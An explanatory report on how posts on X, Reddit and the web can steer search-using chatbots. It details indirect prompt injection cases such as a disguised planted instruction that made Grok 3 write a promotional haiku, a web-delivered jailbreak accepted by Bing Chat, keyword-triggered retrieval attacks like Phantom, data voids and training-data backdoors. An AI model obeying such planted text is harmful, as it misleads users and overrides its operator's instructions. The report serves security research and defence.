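# How Posts Can Steer Chatbots That Search Social Platforms

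## How an assistant that searches social posts builds an answer

Some AI assistants search a social platform before they answer, then write the answer from the posts they find. The best-known is Grok, which the company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter). When a user asks about a storm or a transfer rumour, Grok can search X for posts on the subject, and its language model turns them into a reply. This keeps answers current, but it also lets anyone with an account post text that the model may use, and people have already written posts for that purpose.

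An assistant that searches social posts uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and a language model reads them before answering. In the survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace RAG to a Facebook research team in 2020 and say it was motivated by two weaknesses of language models: their knowledge goes out of date once training ends, and they tend to produce plausible falsehoods where they lack knowledge. Fresh documents help with both if they are true. A company that builds a RAG system for its own staff can choose the documents, but a social platform supplies user-generated content (UGC), which includes posts, comments, profiles and wiki edits that members of the public can write.

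### From the question to the search

Suppose someone asks Grok whether the ferry to a small island is running. The question is added to the model's context window, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. It comes after the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word.

Nothing in the training data can settle whether a ferry sails this morning, so the model needs a search. xAI's *X Search*, a documentation page for developers who build on Grok, lists four functions that the model can call:

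- Keyword search finds posts by their words. It accepts X's advanced search operators and sorts the results by "Top" or "Latest".
- Semantic search finds posts by meaning, so a post about a cancelled sailing can match a query about ferry disruption without sharing a word with it.
- User search finds accounts by name or description.
- Thread fetch brings in one post together with its parent posts and its replies.

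Semantic search needs a word of explanation. In the standard design that Mu and colleagues describe, one model converts the query and every stored piece of text into vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system then scores each text by its closeness to the query. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the text vector *d*:

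cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The score approaches 1 as the directions of the two vectors get closer. A second model often re-orders the best candidates, and the system keeps the top few. xAI says only that its search function matches posts by meaning rather than exact words, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it follows this pattern.

The model chooses which functions to call and how often, and it writes the queries itself. In the ferry case, it might search for the ferry's name, sort by "Latest", find a complaint from a stranded passenger and fetch the thread beneath it. Someone who wants the model to find a post therefore has to write it to match the model's query, which may share few words with the user's question. xAI warns that results vary because the model picks its own queries, so the same question can bring up different posts on different runs. A developer can restrict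 a search to certain accounts or dates, but otherwise any matching post is a candidate.

The developer Simon Willison wrote in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* that an earlier version of Grok on X apparently searched for relevant tweets as part of every response. According to the current documentation, the model may also answer without searching. The developer tool and the Grok account on X may have different settings, and the account also serves as a reply bot, an automated account that answers in public when a user mentions it.

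### What the model reads

The assistant then adds the posts to its context window, alongside the system prompt and the question. The number of posts depends on the searches. In one of xAI's sample outputs, two X searches fetch 44 posts and three user profiles. In another, the assistant fetches 19 posts to answer a question about what SpaceX posted in a single month. The counts include every post of a fetched thread, and a post that two searches return counts twice. These examples aren't averages, but they suggest that a planted post will often be one of a few dozen, most of them by people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

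A developer can also let the model view images and videos in the posts it finds, though this option is off by default. xAI states on its companion page, *Web Search*, that images from its image search are "included in the model context used to write the response".

A language model receives its instructions and the posts it processes in one stream of tokens, whereas a conventional program keeps commands apart from data. The model is trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, so it may also follow instructions in a stranger's post. An operator can label the posts as quoted material, but the label is more text in the same stream, and it works only if the model has learned not to follow instructions in labeled text.

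Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could steer an application someone else was using by putting instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve. Researchers already knew about prompt injection, but had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing text that overrode the application's original instructions. Greshake and colleagues called the new form indirect prompt injection, and listed social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave such text.

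Greshake and colleagues' main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Microsoft had not published its full workings, but the known parts formed much the same chain as Grok's: one component wrote search queries from the conversation, a search engine ran them, and others composed the answer and added citations. The researchers found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat the model's safety rules, but the model followed such a prompt when it came from a web page. In most cases, the injected instruction also stayed in force for the rest of the conversation. These results are for the systems of early 2023, but any assistant built on this chain receives retrieved text and the operator's instructions through the same channel.

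### The answer and its citations

After reading, the model can search again or write its answer. xAI's *Citations*, another page of the developer documentation, describes two ways an answer can come with links to posts. By default, the developer receives a list of every source the model encountered during its search. The text of the answer can also contain numbered links, called inline citations, and the model decides when and where to place them. In xAI's own Python kit, inline citations are off unless the developer asks for them.

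The two records can differ. A source that the model opens but leaves out of the answer as irrelevant still appears in the full list. An answer can also draw on posts without linking to them, because the model may not add inline citations even when they are turned on. A reader who checks every visible link on the ferry answer may therefore miss posts that shaped it. The full list is more complete, but an application's developer decides whether users see it.

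### Other assistants that draw on social posts

Meta brought the same idea to Facebook in June 2026 with AI Mode, a search tab that answers from what people say publicly across its apps, including Groups and Reels (Meta, *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook*, 2026). Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, the written answers in its search engine, draw on more of the web. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that these answers would include previews of public discussions and social media posts, with the author's handle or the community's name beside the link.

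In 2024 Reddit launched Reddit Answers, an assistant that runs on the site's own material. Engadget's *Reddit introduces AI-powered 'Reddit Answers' search feature* reported at the launch that it summarised conversations from all public communities except those marked unsafe for work, with links to the threads. Clubic's *Pour Reddit, la recherche IA est l'avenir, voici pourquoi* reported that it grew from 1 million to 15 million weekly users within a year, citing Reddit's results for the end of 2025. In November 2026 Reddit added AI-written product reviews based on users' conversations, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Is Turning User Conversations Into AI-Powered Product Reviews* (2026).

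Some of these products are more likely than others to use a new post. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit in which Reddit's AI search more often selected comments that were formal and already had many upvotes. A new comment from an unknown account would presumably do worse there than in an X search sorted by "Latest".

Reddit's posts also appear outside Reddit. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* announced access to a live feed of Reddit content, which Google could display and use for training. According to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that data-licensing talks with Google and OpenAI were under way and might end without a deal. He added that Google was still "crawling us as hard as ever".

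### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker can plant

The attacker in the rest of this report is someone who can post on the platform. They can open accounts, write posts, replies and profile text, and test the assistant by asking it questions. They do not control the search engine, the model or the user, so they cannot rewrite the ranking code or the system prompt, or choose what the user asks. They can still try to influence the search results by making a post popular, just as website owners try to rank higher in a search engine. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to borrow the website owners' methods.

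What this attacker does is retrieval poisoning: publishing or altering text so that a search returns it to a model and it changes the answer. The attack happens at answer time. It leaves alone the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. If the author deletes the post, or the search stops returning it, new answers no longer draw on it. Poisoning of training data works on the model itself. There the text enters the material from which a developer trains a model, alters the weights, and can affect answers that involve no search, long after the original post has gone. (The vocabulary varies: Mu and colleagues use "data poisoning" for text that an attacker adds to the collection a RAG system searches.)

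An assistant with a memory can carry planted text from one session into another. Greshake and colleagues showed this with an experimental chat application that saved part of the injected instructions to its notes. The instructions took effect again in a new session once the user asked it to read those notes. Where a company may train on posts as well as display them, as Google may with Reddit's, one post could in principle do damage both through search answers and through training.

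Planted text can take the form of an instruction or a claim. A planted instruction is text in a post that tells the model what to do. For example, a water taxi owner who wants the ferry's customers could write a post telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the water taxi. Indirect prompt injection occurs when a model retrieves and follows such an instruction. A planted claim states something false or promotional as fact and contains no command. The same owner could post that the ferry has engine trouble and will not sail before Monday.

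The planted claim is harder to defend against than the planted instruction. A model can reject the instruction without any information about ferries, because a stranger's post has no authority over it. But to reject the claim, it needs information about whether the ferry is running, which is what it searched X to find. The claim also doesn't look like an attack, since honest passengers write the same sort of post when a ferry really breaks down.

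An assistant that summarises social posts will sometimes pass on harmful advice, even when the posts contain no commands and nobody meant to deceive it. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* described Reddit Answers suggesting heroin and kratom, a plant-based drug, to users interested in pain management.

### Two probabilities

A planted post has to clear two hurdles. Mu and colleagues call them the retrieval condition (the search must return the text for the target question) and the generation condition (the text, once in the context, must lead the model to the answer the attacker wants). Neither is a matter of yes or no in practice, because queries and answers both vary from run to run, so it helps to write them as probabilities:

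P(answer steered) = P(exposure) × P(answer steered given exposure)

Exposure means that a search retrieves the planted text and the system places it in the model's context window. An answer is "steered" if the text changed it in the direction the text's author wanted. The formula needs no third term for questions without exposure because text that never reaches the context window cannot change the answer.

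Suppose 1,000 people ask about the ferry that weekend, and the false report of engine trouble reaches the context window in 200 cases, so exposure is 0.2. If the assistant tells the user in 50 of those 200 cases that the ferry is not sailing, the second factor is 0.25. The product is 0.05, or 50 misled users in 1,000. Halving either factor would reduce that number to 25, whether the platform shows the model fewer false posts or the model becomes less likely to repeat their claims.

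The formula allows the two factors to depend on each other, and they often will. A query about a small island's ferry on a Saturday morning may be a data void, meaning that little reliable material exists for it, so whoever publishes first supplies the results. With few rival posts, the false report is easier to retrieve and the model reads less that contradicts it, so both factors rise. A rare keyword, a string that occurs in almost no posts, pushes exposure towards certainty for any question that contains it, as in a demonstration on Grok 3 that Willison reported. But the formula gives a rate per question. The number of people misled also depends on how many ask, and hardly anyone types such a string unprompted.

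Greshake and colleagues mostly tested Bing Chat by putting instructions in hidden comments on a local web page and having the browser's sidebar read that page. They did this to avoid planting live attacks on the public web. Their experimental applications likewise received prepared content instead of real search results. The tests are therefore evidence about the second factor, what a model does with planted text once it receives it. They did not measure how often a real search would have delivered that text to a real user.

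## Rare keywords that bring up an attacker's post

### The demonstration on Grok 3

In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer, an X user, planted an instruction on a live public platform and left Grok 3, then new, to find it through its own search. Greshake and colleagues had avoided doing this. Stelzer invented a word, FriedGangliaPartyTrap, and published a post saying that Grok would always answer a prompt containing it with a haiku about how glif was the best AI sandbox. The post ended in a line of Unicode characters that resemble Latin letters, a disguise that also causes trouble for filters. Willison at first took them for a language such as Thai. Read as letters, they formed a message to Grok, laid out as if a user had typed it. The message claimed that this user and Stelzer had agreed Grok would play along for research, and it told Grok to write the haiku. When the prompt was the invented word,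 Grok 3 replied with a haiku about Glif dancing free in a vast sandbox.

The disguised message does not contain the name glif, which appears in the plain English sentence above it, where Stelzer told his readers what would happen. Grok apparently took the command from the disguised message and the subject of the haiku from that sentence, so what looked like a report to human readers also shaped the answer.

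Willison called this a classic example of indirect prompt injection and described X as one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for it. As he read it, anyone can post an instruction with a unique keyword, and Grok will then follow that instruction whenever a user's question mentions the keyword.

Grok 3 could not have learned in training to connect FriedGangliaPartyTrap with glif, because the word did not exist before Stelzer coined it. The connection must have come from text that Grok found when it answered. It is much less clear how reliably the trick worked. Stelzer wrote "always", but Willison reproduced a single reply, and neither gave a number of attempts.

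There appears to be no published repeat of the demonstration on a later version of Grok, but X posts could still reach the model after Grok 3. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt that xAI deployed with Grok 4, which states that the model can analyse X posts, user profiles and links. The prompt also instructs Grok to reject inappropriate or vulgar earlier Grok output found in X or web results, so xAI evidently expected retrieved posts to affect answers. The February 2025 result can't show whether a later Grok would still follow an instruction like Stelzer's, because that depends on how xAI trained it.

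### Why an invented word has no competition

A keyword search engine keeps an index of which posts contain each word. The list for "ferry" is long, so the engine has to rank thousands of posts to pick the few that the model will read. But only one post contained FriedGangliaPartyTrap at first. Every ranking method puts a lone result first, so Stelzer didn't need followers or likes, and it didn't matter whether Grok sorted by "Top" or "Latest".

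Ranking starts to matter when the query contains other words as well, as it may when the model writes the query. Many search engines then give each word a weight that grows with its rarity, the inverse document frequency (IDF). In a common version, for a collection of *N* posts of which *n* contain the word,

IDF = ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a collection of one billion posts the formula gives these weights:

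| Posts that contain the word | IDF |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 |
| 100,000,000 (a tenth of all posts) | 2.3 |

This weight is part of BM25, a standard textbook ranking function. BM25 adds up the weights of the query words that a post contains, after adjusting each for how often the word occurs in the post and how long the post is. In a post of average length, a single occurrence counts at the full IDF. A rival post without the invented word would therefore have to match nine query words of the most common kind in the table to outrank Stelzer's. Repeating those words would raise its score only a little, because each further occurrence adds less than the one before. With a usual setting, a word can add no more than 2.2 times its IDF, or about 5.1 for a word found in a tenth of all posts.

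X may rank posts quite differently, and its "Top" order presumably depends partly on popularity. Some engines also return only posts that contain every word of the query, so an extra word chosen by the model could exclude the planted post unless its author had guessed and included that word. None of this matters when the query is only the rare word.

An attacker also needs the post to keep matching the keyword after they add an instruction. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested this on two public collections, one of 5,183 scientific documents and one of 3,633 documents on nutrition and medicine. For each test question, they planted five documents that repeated the question, once with text from a prompt-injection benchmark added and once without. Under BM25, at least one planted document with the injection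 text reached the top ten for every question in the scientific collection and for 87.6% of questions in the other. Adding the text didn't change the ranking quality in the scientific collection and changed it by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the other. The ranking depended almost entirely on the matching words, so an attacker could use the rest of the document for an instruction.

Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, in collections far smaller than X, so their percentages don't carry over to X. In some tests, they gave the attacker only the rarest words of each question. They considered this attacker unusually well informed, because working out which words are rare takes statistics on the whole collection. Stelzer's trick doesn't need those statistics, because someone who invents a word already knows it is rare.

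### Semantic search and the limits of a bare keyword

Rare keywords mainly work against keyword search, because one shared word counts for less in semantic search. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) tried a simple attack on a semantic retriever, using passages that repeated a trigger word many times and ended in a command. With the triggers "xbox", "netflix" and "lebron james", the passages never reached the top five results.

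These are popular words, though, so the attacker's passages had to compete with genuine ones about Xbox consoles or LeBron James, which may account for part of the failure. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) reports that documents written to appear for any question containing "iPhone" did worse than documents aimed at particular questions, and suggests one possible reason is that the word brings up many clean documents. An invented word would face no such competition, but a semantic model has learned no meaning for it and must build a vector from fragments of the word. Neither experiment shows whether an invented word would work better. On X this may not matter to the attacker, because Grok can also use keyword search, and one successful search is enough to put the post in the context window.

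### Glitch tokens are something else

Stelzer wrote that tweeting could "insert glitch tokens into Grok 3". The term "glitch tokens" comes from an earlier discovery about OpenAI's GPT-3, which Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow published in February 2023, according to Fox's *the mystery of peter todd*. N'Diaye's *It Writes Scared* recounts that certain strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd" (with a leading space), caused the model to produce bizarre, evasive or ominous output.

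The usual explanation is that developers choose a model's vocabulary, its list of tokens, from one body of text and then often train the model on another. A string that is common in the first text and nearly absent from the second gets its own token but appears too rarely in training for the model to learn how to handle it. When a user types such a string, the output can be erratic.

Stelzer's word was almost certainly not a single entry in Grok's vocabulary. Grok would have read it as a series of fragments, each of which it had seen many times. The word itself didn't disrupt the model, which read a post and followed it. Posting can't create a true glitch token, because the vocabulary is fixed before training begins, and nobody chooses what a glitch token does. X could have ended Stelzer's effect by removing one post, whereas a developer with a glitch token has to change the vocabulary, train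 the model further or block the string.

### Triggers planted during training

If a post ends up in training data, it can also, in principle, plant a trigger in the model itself. Researchers call such a trigger a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random tokens. If the poisoning worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

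The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the models with 13 billion parameters. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

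Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a second set of experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. Producing gibberish or switching languages is also simpler than promoting a product or a false report.

An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on a public web page would get there. They detected comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. In a simulation, the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a comment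 about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try close to 200,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Some developers now have a model rewrite the training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removes the signal of gibberish attacks but preserves about two-thirds of planted beliefs.

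Stelzer needed only one post and could describe the behaviour he wanted in a sentence. Unlike a backdoor, his trigger would stop working if the post were deleted.

*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes an attack on the search model, a semantic retriever. The attacker poisons the retriever's training data by putting a trigger in both the questions and the passages that answer them. The trained retriever then scores the attacker's passages higher whenever a question contains the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to change the language model, but does have to tamper with both the retriever's training data and the collection it searches.

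### Phantom and triggers that people already use

The main drawback of an invented trigger word is that nobody uses it. Chaudhari and colleagues designed Phantom to avoid this by using triggers that appear in ordinary questions, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity. A single planted document is supposed to appear in the results for any question containing the trigger and for no others.

Since repeating the word had failed, they searched for a string of tokens that does the job. Let *p* be the planted passage, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ a set of unrelated questions without the trigger, and *q*ⱼ + *t* the same question with the trigger *t* added. The attacker looks for the passage that makes this quantity as small as possible:

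*L* = (1/*n*) Σ [ sim(*p*, *q*ⱼ) − sim(*p*, *q*ⱼ + *t*) ]

Here "sim" is the retriever's similarity score. *L* falls as the passage becomes more similar to questions that contain the trigger and less similar to questions that don't. An algorithm changes the string one token at a time, choosing the replacement expected to reduce *L* most. The attacker then adds a command for the language model and, for models that resist the command, a second optimised string that overcomes their safety training.

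The main tests used real user questions from a collection of over 8 million passages, with 25 questions per trigger and five passages retrieved for each question. The planted passage was missing from the retrieved passages for at most 10.7% of the questions. When the attack aimed to make the chatbot express a hostile opinion of Amazon, Xbox or LeBron James, it succeeded on 80% to 96% of questions across four small open models. Without the attack, these models never gave such answers.

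The attack's second aim was to make the assistant say it didn't know. These results are harder to interpret because the models often refused even without an attack. Google's Gemma-7B declined 57.3% of the Spotify questions without the attack and 66.7% with it. GPT-4 refused between 10.7% and 25.3% of the time when attacked with text that could not be tailored to it, but Chaudhari and colleagues report no rate without the attack for comparison. All of these models are now old.

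Phantom also requires much more of the attacker than Stelzer's trick. To compute the swaps, the attacker needs the retriever itself or a close relative. A passage tuned to one retriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on a version of the same retriever with extra training, and never on two other retrievers. Chaudhari and colleagues did, however, get a tuned passage to the top of the results in Nvidia's Chat with RTX, a program that answers from the files on a user's computer, without knowing which retriever it used. Success also depends on the chosen word. They tried 198 words, and for roughly half of them the attack succeeded at most once. Nobody appears to have reported a Phantom attack on X, whose retriever outsiders can't inspect.

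Other researchers have built different kinds of triggers. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) groups Phantom with attacks triggered when a question's meaning meets a certain condition or its vector contains a certain pattern. In all of these attacks, the planted text stays hidden from most users, so an operator who tests the assistant with ordinary questions will see nothing wrong. This makes a trigger useful even to an attacker who could reach everyone.

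### The claim about Qwen 2.5-Max

Around the time of Stelzer's post, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed a similar success on the open web. According to his account, reported by The Stack, an 11-word prompt led Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model to use its search tool, which retrieved instructions he had planted online months earlier. The model then produced obscene rap lyrics that it should have refused to write. Commenters claimed to have done the same with other models.

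This account relies on Pliny's word and outside experts' interpretations. Some observers thought the seeded pages had got into Qwen's training data. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that he would classify the case as indirect prompt injection, in which a key phrase led the search to Pliny's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. He added that it could turn into data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages. Rerunning the prompt with search turned off would distinguish between the two explanations, because a trigger learned in training would still work. The Stack doesn't mention anyone running this test.

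If the claim is accurate, it adds to Stelzer's result by showing that text left online can affect an assistant that didn't exist when the text was written. Stelzer's post was fresh, but Pliny's pages had been online for months when a model that Alibaba had only just released retrieved them.

### Who would type the word

Neither demonstration had a victim. Pliny wrote both the seeded pages and the prompt, and Stelzer had to tell people which word to type. A rare keyword is a threat only if it can end up in a stranger's question.

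A user may not have to type the rare keyword, because Grok writes its own search queries and the word only has to end up in one of them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok on X from March to May 2025, along with Grok's replies. Users made 79.8% of the requests in reply to an existing post. Of all requests, 36.6% asked for information and 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim, often in a few words such as "Is this true?". A question that short contains nothing to search for, so the search terms have to come from the post above it. If that post contains an unfamiliar word, Grok may well search for it. The study did not record Grok's queries, so how often this happens is unknown.

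Names seem to be the rare words that people are most likely to type. A new app, small company or software package may appear in hardly any posts on the day it launches, and people ask about it because they know nothing about it. Simonovich worried that an attacker could publish a malicious software package and seed pages about it, leading a developer's AI assistant to recommend it. A private person's name can be just as rare. An employer or a first date who asks Grok about someone with an unusual surname could receive an answer based on one hostile post. Such names overlap with data voids, which can also form around common words.

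An attacker's post loses some of its advantage when the name it targets becomes popular. Once a product has 1,000 posts about it, the IDF of its name in the table above has dropped from 20.3 to 13.8. More importantly, the attacker's post now competes with 999 others, probably including the company's own announcement, and in a search sorted by "Latest", newer posts soon push an early one down. The attacker has longer if the name stays obscure, or if the post targets a common misspelling that the company never uses.

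Hashtags have the same weakness. An attacker can invent one and try to make people wonder what it means, but a hashtag that catches on fills up with other people's posts. The attack works best early, when enough people have seen the hashtag to ask about it but few have used it in posts.

Copied prompts are a more dependable way to get users to enter the keyword. People share prompts that are supposed to get better results from an assistant, and a user may paste one without reading it closely. The attacker could put the whole instruction in the prompt, but a harmless-looking keyword is less likely to arouse suspicion than an open command. The keyword also lets the attacker change the effect later, by deleting the post and publishing a different one with the same keyword, while the prompt keeps circulating unchanged.

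All these routes bring the attack to some real users, but mostly in small numbers or for a short time. If 20 people ask about an obscure name, the planted post reaches the context window every time, and half of the answers repeat its claims, the attacker misleads 10 people. If 100,000 people ask an ordinary question about an election or a storm, a planted post is retrieved only 1% of the time, and half of those answers repeat its claims, the attacker misleads 500. A rare keyword therefore suits an attacker with a particular person or company in mind, but reaching a large audience requires competing for the words that people already use.

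## Reaching ordinary questions without a special keyword

Most people ask an assistant about storms, elections or restaurants in everyday words, and an attacker's post is then one of thousands that could be used in the answer. The attacker can avoid much of that competition by finding an ordinary question that nobody has answered well, or by adding text to a page that searches already return.

### Questions with little reliable material

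A question that nobody has answered well leads to a data void, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in May 2018. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) contrast "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving", which far fewer people search for. They call data voids "a security vulnerability" and warn that the voids are often hard to detect.

Manipulators can also create a data void by coining a term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who did this without promoting any single website. They built up enough material around the term that anyone who searched for it would find page after page. FriedGangliaPartyTrap was also a coined term, but with only one post behind it.

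An assistant makes a data void harder to notice because it can turn a short list of odd websites into a confident paragraph. Someone who ran the search themselves would see the websites and might distrust them.

### Grok's surname

In July 2025, Grok 4 hit a data void when asked "What is your surname?" According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet for one. Its searches found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that the model then gave this name to a user.

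This could happen without anyone intending an attack. The people who spread the meme were presumably writing for each other, and the question contains no unusual word. Plenty had been written about Grok online, but no reliable page could give its surname, so a joke was the closest match.

The statement described a similar problem with the question "What do you think?" Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for what xAI or Elon Musk, who owns X, might have said on the topic. Musk's posts could therefore shape the answer to a question that didn't mention him. xAI soon changed Grok's prompts to deal with both problems. It didn't say how often either had occurred, and outsiders can't check its explanation against Grok's search records.

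### An invented hot-dog contest

A question about something that doesn't exist is especially likely to lead to a data void, because honest people have little reason to write about it. Early in 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain exploited this, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

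Germain also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer searched Google for them while recording the podcast, and the AI Overview named two of them. This was a single search, but Germain didn't run it himself.

Hardly anyone would ask either question unprompted. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google's search data for the hot-dog topic was a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. Companies use the same method on questions people do ask by publishing lists of the best products in their field with their own at the top. Germain mentioned a study, which he didn't name, in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases when asked for the best of something.

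Once someone has filled a void, a latecomer may find it hard to displace them. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he is right, a correction can help a false claim in search results, at least when the model doesn't process the page as a correction.

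### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether a Russian propaganda network is doing something similar on a much larger scale. The network, called Pravda, consists of websites that translate material from pro-Kremlin sources in bulk. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably trying to manipulate AI systems more than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", which covers planting text either in training data or where a chatbot's search will find it.

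The usually quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. According to a report archived in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard's staff asked each chatbot about 15 false stories the network had spread, wording the questions about each story in three styles, which they called innocent, leading and malign. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no answer.

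Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard's audit for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also objected that some prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that NewsGuard had counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

They then ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Each question asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. They used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

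Three of the questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and no answers to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the ten narrower questions. Alyukov and colleagues had reused five of those from NewsGuard and modelled the other five on very specific Pravda stories. They concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda when they could find little else, and that successful grooming would have produced citations for the general questions too.

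The averages combine very different rates for each chatbot. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 80 answers to the narrow questions (35%), Grok-2 did so in six answers, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never did. Most of these citations came with some warning, but about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing a false claim presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers without citing Pravda. Those errors may have had nothing to do with the network, although a chatbot can use a page it doesn't cite. The 5% is therefore a poor measure of how well the network's pages steer chatbots.

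Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. One of NewsGuard's three question styles assumed that the false story was true, and another imitated a user who wanted to spread it, while Alyukov and colleagues asked neutrally whether each claim was true. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and results varied widely between products. In a May 2025 NewsGuard audit, Anthropic's Claude gave false information for 3 of 45 prompts and cited Pravda in none of those answers, though it did worse in a 2026 audit.

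The two explanations are compatible. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argued that the findings of Alyukov and colleagues don't contradict NewsGuard's, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Lawfare described disinformation as exploiting data voids, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, described grooming itself as an attempt to target them. Alyukov and colleagues conceded that a campaign could target voids, but doubted that Pravda was doing so. They pointed out that Pravda translates everything, whether or not Western media have covered the story, whereas a network aiming at voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

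That argument is weaker than it looks, because finding data voids takes effort, while translating in bulk takes little and will fill some of them by chance. The study is good evidence that planted pages get into chatbots' answers on narrow questions with little competing coverage. It is much weaker evidence of what the network's operators intended, though a false answer misleads the user whatever the intent.

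Blocking the network's websites may not be enough. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and instead cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. Alyukov and colleagues still recorded Copilot citing Pravda sites on 22 April, so the change can't have been complete. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. But that audit used ten false claims from the news in general, so it doesn't show whether Pravda has become more or less successful.

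### Adding text to a page that already ranks

Data voids mostly affect people who ask unusual questions. To reach people who ask popular ones, an attacker can add a comment to a page that already ranks well. If Google returns a Reddit thread to people who ask about brunch in Detroit, it will probably keep returning that thread after the attacker comments on it.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this at Cornell Tech and named the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP) in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Earlier work on attacking RAG systems, such as PoisonedRAG, mostly assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection. Zhang and colleagues asked which pages an outsider could actually edit and how often an assistant would retrieve them.

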